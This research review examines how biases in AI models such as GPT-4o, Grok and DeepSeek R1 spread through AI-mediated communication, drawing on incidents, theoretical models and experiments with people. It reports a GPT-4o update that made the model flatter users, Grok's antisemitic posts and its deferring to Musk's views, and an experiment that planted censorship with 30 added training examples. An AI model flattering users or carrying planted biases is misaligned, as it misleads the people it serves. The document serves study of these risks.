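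OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company unintentionally made its model more flattering after combining several changes that each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those some users had given a thumbs-up, so their feedback altered the model for everyone. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

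OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

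The update could have affected many people, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But they were all using OpenAI's own product, and there is no good evidence that the update changed anyone else's. Both of OpenAI's statements discuss ChatGPT and do not mention the models that other companies call through its API. The software developer Simon Willison describes ChatGPT's model as a "custom GPT-4o" (Willison (2025)), so a company using another version of GPT-4o would not necessarily have received the update.

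Sycophancy also does less than most biases to make users think alike. A model that favours one political party pushes all its users the same way, but a sycophantic model pushes each user towards what they already think, so its users can end up further apart.

### Grok's instructions and Grok's training

xAI's chatbot Grok had several failures in 2025. They had different causes, and so different chances of reaching other companies' products. Grok is available as a separate chatbot and as an account, @grok, that replies to posts on the social network X. Users often ask it to explain what other people have written, so a slanted instruction can also affect how they understand each other.

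After an update on 14 May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of the US Congress sent to the company that July. xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. The lawmakers asked what checks xAI had introduced, because a second incident had since occurred.

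Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI gave a slightly different explanation in a statement reposted on *Groks instructies*. It blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was active for 16 hours and made the bot susceptible to extremist posts on X.

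xAI ran experiments to find the instructions responsible and identified three, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which would encourage it to answer an extremist in kind. xAI presumably meant the bot to be blunt and engaging, but said that the results were undesired. It removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

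By "upstream", xAI meant an earlier step in its own product. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, businesses that called the model directly with their own instructions would not have received the slanted instructions. The reports describe posts on X, not other companies' products. The model may still have contributed, because the same instructions might not lead another model to praise Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part. Giving the three instructions to several companies' models would be a simple test of this.

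Another fault appeared within days, and this one seems to have come partly from the model itself. When asked for an opinion, the newly released Grok 4 often searched for what its owner, Elon Musk, had said. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?". Grok 4 had no official instruction to do this. xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) also quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and should find out what the company or Musk thought.

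xAI first changed the instructions and said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before* (2025). The new instructions would not have protected a company that used Grok 4 with its own prompt and a search tool. Such a company would have had to write a similar instruction itself or wait for the new model. This shows how the bias could have spread to other products, but the tests were of xAI's own chatbot and don't show that it did.

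### Political answers in Chinese models

Chinese developers release many models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and train further. Some of these models refuse questions about subjects such as Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them with the government's position. The restrictions are deliberate, because Chinese rules have required AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "socialist core values" since August 2023. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes a 2024 standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

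The rules apply to services in China, but they may also affect a foreign company that downloads a model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible sources of a restriction: the training text, later fine-tuning, or a filter applied to the finished answers. The downloaded model would include any restrictions from training or fine-tuning, but not a separate filter.

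At least some of the restrictions are built into the downloadable model. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and three American models did not treat as unsafe. The censorship persisted in copies of R1 that people ran on their own computers. Only 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

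*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by testing ten models with requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional country. Because only the country changed, general caution about harmful requests can't explain the difference. The gap also appeared in open-weight models. Requests to mobilise people triggered more refusals than other requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

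A model can give answers that favour Beijing without having a Chinese upstream model. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. These models may have learned from Chinese text shaped by censorship.

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but those of the version hosted by Amazon did not. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out.

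### What remains after further training

Ito and Takaguchi tested whether the restrictions survive when another company adapts the model. They found 19 openly available Japanese models, from six companies, built on Qwen or DeepSeek models. Some of these models were registered as "domestic base models" in a government-backed programme. The researchers put 300 questions in Chinese, from a test set for the national standard, to four of the Japanese models built on Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

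Two of the four Japanese models refused or hedged on none of the questions, and the other two did so on 11% and 35.7%. The average was 54% for the nine Qwen models in the test and 5.8% for the Llama models. One Japanese model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". The restrictions had therefore carried over to some models made outside China. All four models had gone through further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why their results differed so much.

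The percentages only roughly measure how much political bias survived. Some questions asked for help with spreading false information, which a model might refuse for other reasons, and one Llama model refused 21.3%. The phrase search would also miss stock answers that contain no refusal, by far the most common kind of censorship in R1. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and confirmed that the bias was weaker in the two models with no refusals. They did not name the Japanese models, so readers can't compare each one with the Qwen model it came from.

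The results for distillation are more reassuring. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of these models' answers to the 10,030 prompts. They had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would have scored lower than R1. But the smaller models' rates are also far below the 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model.

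One likely reason is that the 800,000 examples contained few censored answers. When Naseh and colleagues added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the student censored 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. A student can easily learn a bias that is visible in its training examples, as happened with the planted advertisement in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments.

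The low rates for DeepSeek's distilled models are disputed, however. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model adapted by DeepSeek refused many topics sensitive to the Chinese government that the original Llama model did not refuse. Naseh and colleagues reported a rate of 0.15% for what appears to be the same model. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model would refuse, while Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts, most from Reddit and Twitter. This difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

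In July 2026 the AI company CTGT reported that distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into GPT-OSS, an American open-weight model, did not transfer DeepSeek's censorship. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the test, which used 152 pairs of prompts, one about China and one not. CTGT acknowledges in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that research on subliminal learning predicts this result when the teacher and student models start from different weights. It plans to test a student from a Chinese model family next. The finding is useful to a bank that wants to teach an American model financial reasoning, but it doesn't apply to a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model directly.

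### Training the restrictions out

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports testing the new model on more than 1,000 examples to check that it would discuss such subjects. Naseh and colleagues tested the new model independently and found none of R1's censorship in its answers to their 10,030 prompts.

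However, the censorship returned in a compressed version of the model. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision, to make it cheaper to run. Rager and colleagues found that a smaller R1 1776 model refused ten groups of China-related topics when quantized but none of them at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but had been running the quantized one in its live service. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025. Retraining had apparently suppressed the restrictions without fully erasing them, since a small change to the weights brought them back.

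Some American products also have a Chinese upstream model. Cursor built its coding assistant Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier Kimi model was highly censored in Chinese. Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest went into its own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

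That proportion is a poor guide to whether any political restrictions remain. Cursor's training was for programming and probably included little that would change how a model talks about Taiwan. The experiment with 30 added examples also suggests that the content of training data can matter more than its quantity. Programmers may rarely ask their coding assistant about Taiwan, so a remaining restriction might do little harm in Cursor. It could matter more if another company used the same model to summarise the news.

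## Theories of how AI mediation shifts opinions and norms

In AI-mediated communication, an AI edits, filters or explains what people say to one another. People learn from each other's messages what others think and what they can say without causing offence. If one model alters millions of those messages in the same direction, people could pick up its bias and pass it on without the AI's help. Theories predict different effects depending on how much people influence one another and how easily they can correct the AI.

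### How approval and disapproval sustain norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to explain how people know what behaviour is appropriate, especially among strangers. They argue that people seldom calculate the consequences of their actions and mostly act on learned expectations of what fits the situation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, divide this process into three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do here? People usually answer these questions without noticing, by continuing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text. For example, someone entering a library lowers their voice without first weighing up the options.

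In this theory, a convention is behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done it before. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is a norm if people across a society, including strangers, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. People therefore learn both how to behave and how to react to those who behave differently.

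The content of a norm is partly arbitrary, because a community could have settled on something else, but the norm can still matter to the people who hold it. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century Russia endured persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.

Sanctions also teach people who merely hear about them. If you tell a friend that the president's behaviour was appalling, you don't punish the president, but your friend learns what your community expects of presidents. The more often people see others condemn a behaviour, the more likely they are to condemn it themselves, so a bandwagon can start. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers learn existing norms from the reactions they observe, and that this process therefore normally keeps those norms stable.

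A large enough group can change a norm, but one person can't, since a single new example counts for little against all the old ones. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25% of the members. Theories in which people do weigh costs and benefits can also produce tipping points, so the prediction of a tipping point doesn't depend on the rest of Leibo and colleagues' theory.

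### When one model supplies much of the approval

The steps so far come from Leibo and colleagues. We can infer from them what would happen if one AI model supplied much of the approval that people see, but only with further assumptions.

People would have to treat the model's reactions as a sign of what their community thinks, and they might not. According to the theory, people also learn which acts count as disapproval, so they could learn to ignore a machine's warning. But they have learned to care about likes and reposts. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of a social network in which users who received more of these for posts condemning others tended to write more such posts over the following days.

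The model would also have to react in much the same way wherever people meet it. It would then have the effect of a large, coordinated group, which is what the theory says it takes to change a norm. Suppose 10% of people object to a certain expression, and others join in once a quarter of the reactions they see are objections. If a model that always objects supplies a share a of the visible reactions, the total share of objections is

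a + (1 − a) × 0.10.

This reaches 25% when a is one-sixth. The 25% threshold comes from an experiment on people and may be quite different for reactions to posts. Below the threshold, the model's objections would add to the total without starting a bandwagon. Whether any real model supplies as much as a sixth of the reactions people see is an empirical question.

If a bandwagon started, replacing the model might not end it, even if the bias began as an accident of training. By then people would be objecting to the expression themselves, and newcomers would learn the norm from them.

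The effect on norms also depends on the kind of mediation. A public critical comment conveys disapproval to bystanders. A filter that silently deletes posts conveys no disapproval, but people see fewer examples of whatever it removes. An editing tool changes the examples themselves, because readers take the edited wording for the writer's own. Leibo and colleagues hold that repetition, not reflection, changes the norms people follow automatically, so small edits could be effective even if nobody notices them.

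The theory also gives a reason to expect less uniformity. Comedy forums and technical support forums have different norms about what is appropriate, and a model that adapted to each community would strengthen a different norm in each. A model that applies one standard everywhere is more likely to produce a single society-wide norm.

### Edits that change the stance of a post

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change the opinion in a post when asked only to improve the writing. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026. The researchers told nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to keep the user's voice and meaning. The models either polished Twitter posts or turned one-sentence arguments into posts. Together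 the two tasks covered 13 contested topics.

The researchers measured opinions with five classifiers that compare a text with typical texts for and against a topic. The combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and put 87% of the original posts on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the same side, because a writer would probably reject an edit that contradicted their view.

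Even so, nearly every model had a consistent bias on nearly every topic. When Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, polished posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and against atheism on the sixth. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift probably comes from a preference for upbeat wording rather than a political leaning. One of the three prompts asked the model to make the post more engaging, which would encourage such wording.

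Some edits reversed a post's stance. One edit turned a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax into a sincere warning about Arctic ice. The table shows how often Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed posts in each direction.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT: against to in favour | GPT: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
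| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Classifier errors must account for some of these reversals, and a classifier might mistake a politer tone for support. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest checking the scores with human readers. As one useful check, they added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions, and the biases moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

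Models from different families had largely similar biases, so a platform that switched suppliers might keep much of the bias. A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how it edited posts. The models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked directly, for example, but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

### How a bias can grow as opinions spread

To find out what such edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence that other researchers have tested in experiments with people. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their starting opinion with the opinions they see around them. The AI alters the opinions they see:

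xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion.
- λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion.
- Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i. The influences on each person add up to 1.
- f(x) is the opinion that others perceive after the AI has edited or explained a message expressing the opinion x.

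In the simplest version, the AI pulls every message part of the way towards a fixed point:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

Here m is the weight the original opinion keeps, and ν is the neutral point, the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

If the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once, and nobody influenced anyone else, the average expressed opinion would move by

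B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)),

where x̄(0) is the average starting opinion. This is the one-off bias. With social influence, the average opinion settles at a new level, and Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the resulting shift is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × B.

The fraction is the amplification factor. The result requires everyone to be equally stubborn, with stubbornness λ, and everyone to have the same total influence on others. Under those conditions the average opinion wouldn't move at all without the AI. With it, the average x̄ stops moving when

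x̄ = λx̄(0) + (1 − λ)(mx̄ + (1 − m)ν),

and solving this for x̄ gives the factor above.

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.8 and the average starting opinion is 0.45. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07. In the first round, people see opinions that average 0.52 instead of 0.45. They give 30% of the weight to their starting opinions, so their own average rises to about 0.50. They then express these new opinions, which the AI pulls upward again. The average reaches 0.53 after two rounds and settles at about 0.56. The amplification factor is 0.7/0.44, or 1.59, so a one-off bias of 0.07 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.11.

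The opinions people see have moved even further, to an average of 0.61, because the AI still edits every message. A person who opposes the majority would therefore think it is larger or firmer than it is. That could discourage dissent, since Leibo and colleagues describe how people keep quiet about a norm they dislike when they expect speaking up to do them too much harm. This link between the two theories is an inference.

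The bias doesn't always grow. The amplification factor is above 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible if people give at least half the weight to their starting opinions. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the factor would be 0.83 and the shift about 0.06, less than the one-off bias. A stronger pull causes a larger overall shift but a smaller amplification factor. If m were 0.5 and λ were still 0.3, the one-off bias would be 0.175, the factor 1.08 and the shift 0.19.

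The shift also lasts only while the AI remains in use. If the platform switched it off, the average would drift back to 0.45, because people in this model never give up their starting opinions. In the example, less than a fifth of the shift would remain after five rounds. Under the theory of appropriateness, the shift could outlast the AI, because people who have adopted a norm can sustain it by themselves.

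### Simulations on real social networks

The formula assumes that the AI alters everyone's messages and that f, which describes its edits, is linear. Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped both assumptions in simulations on a Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They estimated f for each topic from Gemma's edits and applied it to only some users' posts. Starting opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and each simulation ran for 100 rounds.

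In one set of simulations, the population began slightly against abortion and would have stayed there without the AI. The more people used it, the more favourable the average opinion became. Across topics, opinion tended to move in the direction of the AI's bias, and the effect was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority view. Results on Facebook and Google Plus networks were similar.

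With 60% of users relying on the AI, the shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the largest figure from a range of settings, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. The ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is very small. In the linear formula, the factor is always below (1 − λ)/λ, so it could reach 8.9 only if people gave about 10% or less of the weight to their starting opinions. Irregularities in real edits may have increased the shift in the simulations. One edit in the study raised a feminist post's score from 0.70 to 0.97, strengthening the opinion instead of pulling it towards a middle point.

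These simulations used real networks and edits but modeled people's reactions. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the values for stubbornness, and the simulated users never noticed or corrected an edit. The simulations therefore show that a small bias can grow under plausible-looking conditions, but not that it has grown on any platform.

### An instruction that tilted Grok's explanations

An AI can also mediate between people by explaining a post to its readers. In X's "Explain this post" feature, Grok writes three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature by sending X's published prompt to Grok 4.1 Fast through xAI's API, with each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Five runs per post produced 1,170 points. GPT-5.4 judged whether each point supported abortion, opposed it or was neutral.

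Grok supported the post's side in 35% of its points on pro-choice posts and opposed it in 10%. On pro-life posts, it supported the post's side in more than half of its points and opposed it in 4%. After accounting for repeated tests of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

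The published prompt contained four guidelines for a good answer, so the researchers repeated the test with each one removed in turn. Only one significantly affected the bias. It called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for bold and unconcerned with others' approval), and including it widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

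The judge may have had its own bias, but every version of the test used the same judge, so that bias is unlikely to explain why removing one sentence had such a large effect. A more serious limitation is that the posts dated from 2016 and covered only one subject. The researchers also reproduced the feature through the API instead of testing the live version on X.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended this result. Like the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, it applied only to Grok on X, but this single sentence could bias the explanations for everyone who used the feature. The audit doesn't show whether the same sentence would bias another company's model in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would prevent such a bias.

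### Users who correct the AI

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) reaches a more reassuring conclusion by assuming that people know what they want and will correct the AI if doing so is worth the effort. Its example is a journalist who uses an AI to write an article. If the AI is further to the right than she is, she can accept its draft, spend time steering it towards her own view, or write the article herself.

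In the model, a user who wants an output θ gives the AI an imprecise description, s. The AI combines it with its default, μ_A:

output = ws + (1 − w)μ_A.

The more precise the description, the larger the weight w. The user chooses the precision that minimises

(expected squared difference between the output and θ) + c × (information given to the AI).

Here c is the cost of interaction, which is high if the AI is awkward to instruct or the user is in a hurry. Castro and colleagues write it as λ, but it is unrelated to stubbornness. Information has its standard mathematical definition, so a perfectly precise description would have infinite cost. Users can also do the work themselves at a fixed cost.

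For example, suppose users' preferences have a standard deviation of 1, the AI assumes the same spread, and working without the AI takes too much effort to be worthwhile. A user whose preference is 2 units from the AI's default will correct two-thirds of the gap on average if c is 2, half of it if c is 4, and none of it if c is 14 or more. But when c is 2, a user only 1 unit from the default finds no correction worthwhile and ends up a full unit from what they wanted, while the more unusual user ends up about 0.67 units away on average. Castro and colleagues find that, in general, users between the most typical and the most unusual lose the most of their own voice.

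They define the AI's bias as the distance between its default and the population's average preference, and societal bias as the distance between the average output and that preference. They prove that societal bias is never larger than the AI's bias. Societal bias disappears as the effort of correcting the AI, or of working without it, falls to zero, and approaches the AI's bias if both require extreme effort. When everyone uses the AI, societal bias rises with the effort of interacting with it, so a tool that offers quick suggestions and little chance to adjust them would pass on more of its bias than one that is easy to instruct.

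The model may also explain why a bias could go unnoticed. If the AI's default moves slightly to the right, right-leaning users gain almost as much satisfaction as left-leaning users lose, so the average barely changes. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings might see no problem, even though people's articles had moved to the right.

Castro and colleagues find that even an unbiased AI reduces diversity, because users who accept something close to the default produce a narrower range of work than they would alone. If the developer then trains the next model on that work, the range can narrow again. When everyone uses the AI and no preference lies beyond a certain distance from the average, all outputs eventually become identical. If there is no such limit and a few people have arbitrarily extreme preferences, this can't happen in a finite number of rounds. Letting people work without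 the AI also prevents complete collapse, because those with the most unusual preferences stop using it and their work restores some variety to the training data. Since the AI starts unbiased in this part of the analysis, these results concern the range of what people express, not a drift in one direction.

### Why the two models give different answers

Castro and colleagues' limit on societal bias is compatible with the growth that Tsirtsis and colleagues found, because the two papers measure the AI's bias differently. In the earlier example, the AI's neutral point was 0.8 and the average opinion was 0.45. Castro and colleagues would define the AI's bias as the difference, 0.35, which is well above the lasting shift of 0.11. The shift can't exceed this bias for any values in the linear formula, because the AI can pull the average towards its neutral point but not past it. Tsirtsis and colleagues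 instead compare the lasting shift with the effect of a single round of edits, which was 0.07 in the example.

The models differ more in what happens after someone publishes an edited text. Castro and colleagues assume fixed preferences and no social influence, so a biased article doesn't change what its readers want to write. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that readers partly adopt the opinions they see and then express them in messages that the AI also edits. Without social influence, the bias can't grow beyond its one-off effect unless the AI changes.

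Users in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model accept every edit, whereas users in Castro and colleagues' model know the AI's default and decide how much to resist it. If users in the first model could correct the AI's edits, the shift would be smaller but still amplified. For example, if users in the earlier example undid half of the AI's pull, m would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The one-off bias would halve to 0.035, but the amplification factor would rise from 1.59 to 1.89 because more of each person's changed opinion would reach others. The lasting shift would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.11 to about 0.07.

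Experiments on assisted writing can measure how much people correct the AI's output in practice. Castro and colleagues' reasoning suggests that small biases will often survive, because users don't bother to change a default that is close to what they want. For example, a user may accept a post that comes back slightly more enthusiastic than the original.

Correction is also much harder when the AI explains other people's messages. Someone who writes with an AI knows what they meant and can check the result against it. A reader who asks Grok to explain a stranger's post may not know what the stranger meant, and the stranger may never see the explanation. The protection that Castro and colleagues describe therefore applies mainly to writing tools.

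## Experiments with people and with groups of models

The theories of amplification depend on assumptions about how people react to AI. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, people partly adopt the opinions they see, while in Castro and colleagues' model, their preferences never change. Experiments can test these assumptions, but most measure reactions within a single session.

### Learning a bias from an AI

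In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a small human bias could grow by passing through an AI and back to people. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

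The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When a picture does little to help predict the answer, a model's best guess is the more common one. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% marked "more sad". The classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

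Another 50 people worked with the biased classifier for 300 trials. They gave their own answer before seeing the classifier's, so the researchers could tell whether they had learned the bias or were only deferring to the classifier. The share of their own answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with it to 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. People who saw another person's answers instead did not become significantly more biased.

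The classifier was more biased than the human partners, and it was also labelled as an AI. To separate these influences, the researchers gave some participants a false label. Participants reached 55.3% in the last block when they thought the classifier's answers came from a person, and 54.6% when they thought human answers came from an AI. Both the answers and the label therefore contributed.

People in this experiment moved towards the AI's bias but not past it, which fits both theories. The growth beyond the original human bias came from the classifier. People working alone tended to correct themselves. The first group's bias fell from about 7 points in the first block to 2 in later ones.

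In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated this by 25 points, their average bias had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Bias rose by 5 points among 50 other people who spent five blocks of trials with the algorithm. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people learned from both the biased and the accurate algorithm. They believed the accurate one had influenced them more, but the researchers found that both had influenced them equally.

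In their last experiment, Glickman and Sharot studied a social stereotype using a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants saw six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers did not test how long any of these effects last.

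### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from a model instructed to argue for one side. People whose model favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction.

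In a later survey of participants' own opinions, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable model. The effect on opinions was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect of 0.5 on what people wrote. Some people therefore published arguments that they did not fully believe, and readers could still take these for their real views.

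People who finished quickly moved further towards the model's opinion, so haste explains part of the effect on writing. But those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved significantly. More than half of the participants who disagreed with the model called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. The whole task took about six minutes on average, and the researchers did not contact the participants again.

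This experiment didn't measure opinions beforehand, which is a weakness. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues did. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, but this comparison is less reliable than one between random groups because those people chose not to accept any.

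In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' right to vote, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not. Because the gap came before the writing, the study still measured only the immediate effect. Across both experiments, about three-quarters of participants who had AI help considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

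These findings count against Castro and colleagues' assumption that writers know what they want and that the AI doesn't change it. They also suggest an influence missing from Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, in which an AI changes a writer's opinion only through other people's edited messages. Here the AI changed the writer's opinion directly, which would add to any effect on readers. But the researchers had told these assistants to take a side. An ordinary editing tool has a weaker bias, and its effect on opinions may not be proportionally smaller.

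A writing assistant can also counter a common stereotype. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people evaluated two applicants, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. For some participants, the assistant suggested words such as "analytical" and "ambitious" for Jennifer. Other participants got either words such as "supportive" or neutral words. Suggestions for John were always neutral.

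The suggestions had a large effect on the evaluations but little on the decision. With neutral suggestions, 41% of participants chose to hire Jennifer, compared with 44% with the "analytical" ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants offered Jennifer $984 less than John on average with neutral suggestions and $356 less with "analytical" ones. Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that the assistant removed the salary gap, because the $356 gap was not statistically significant. But that doesn't show that it was reliably smaller than the $984 gap. The gap was also smaller with stereotypically feminine words ($671) than with neutral ones, which is hard to explain if the wording determined the salary. The "analytical" words also made fewer people expect to enjoy working with Jennifer.

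### Hiring with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers would catch an AI's bias in hiring. They recruited 528 Americans, who completed 1,526 usable hiring tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified and either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group by two to one.

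Everyone did the first task without AI. The later ones came with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs, and also tested its mirror image. A severely biased AI recommended only candidates from one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
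|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
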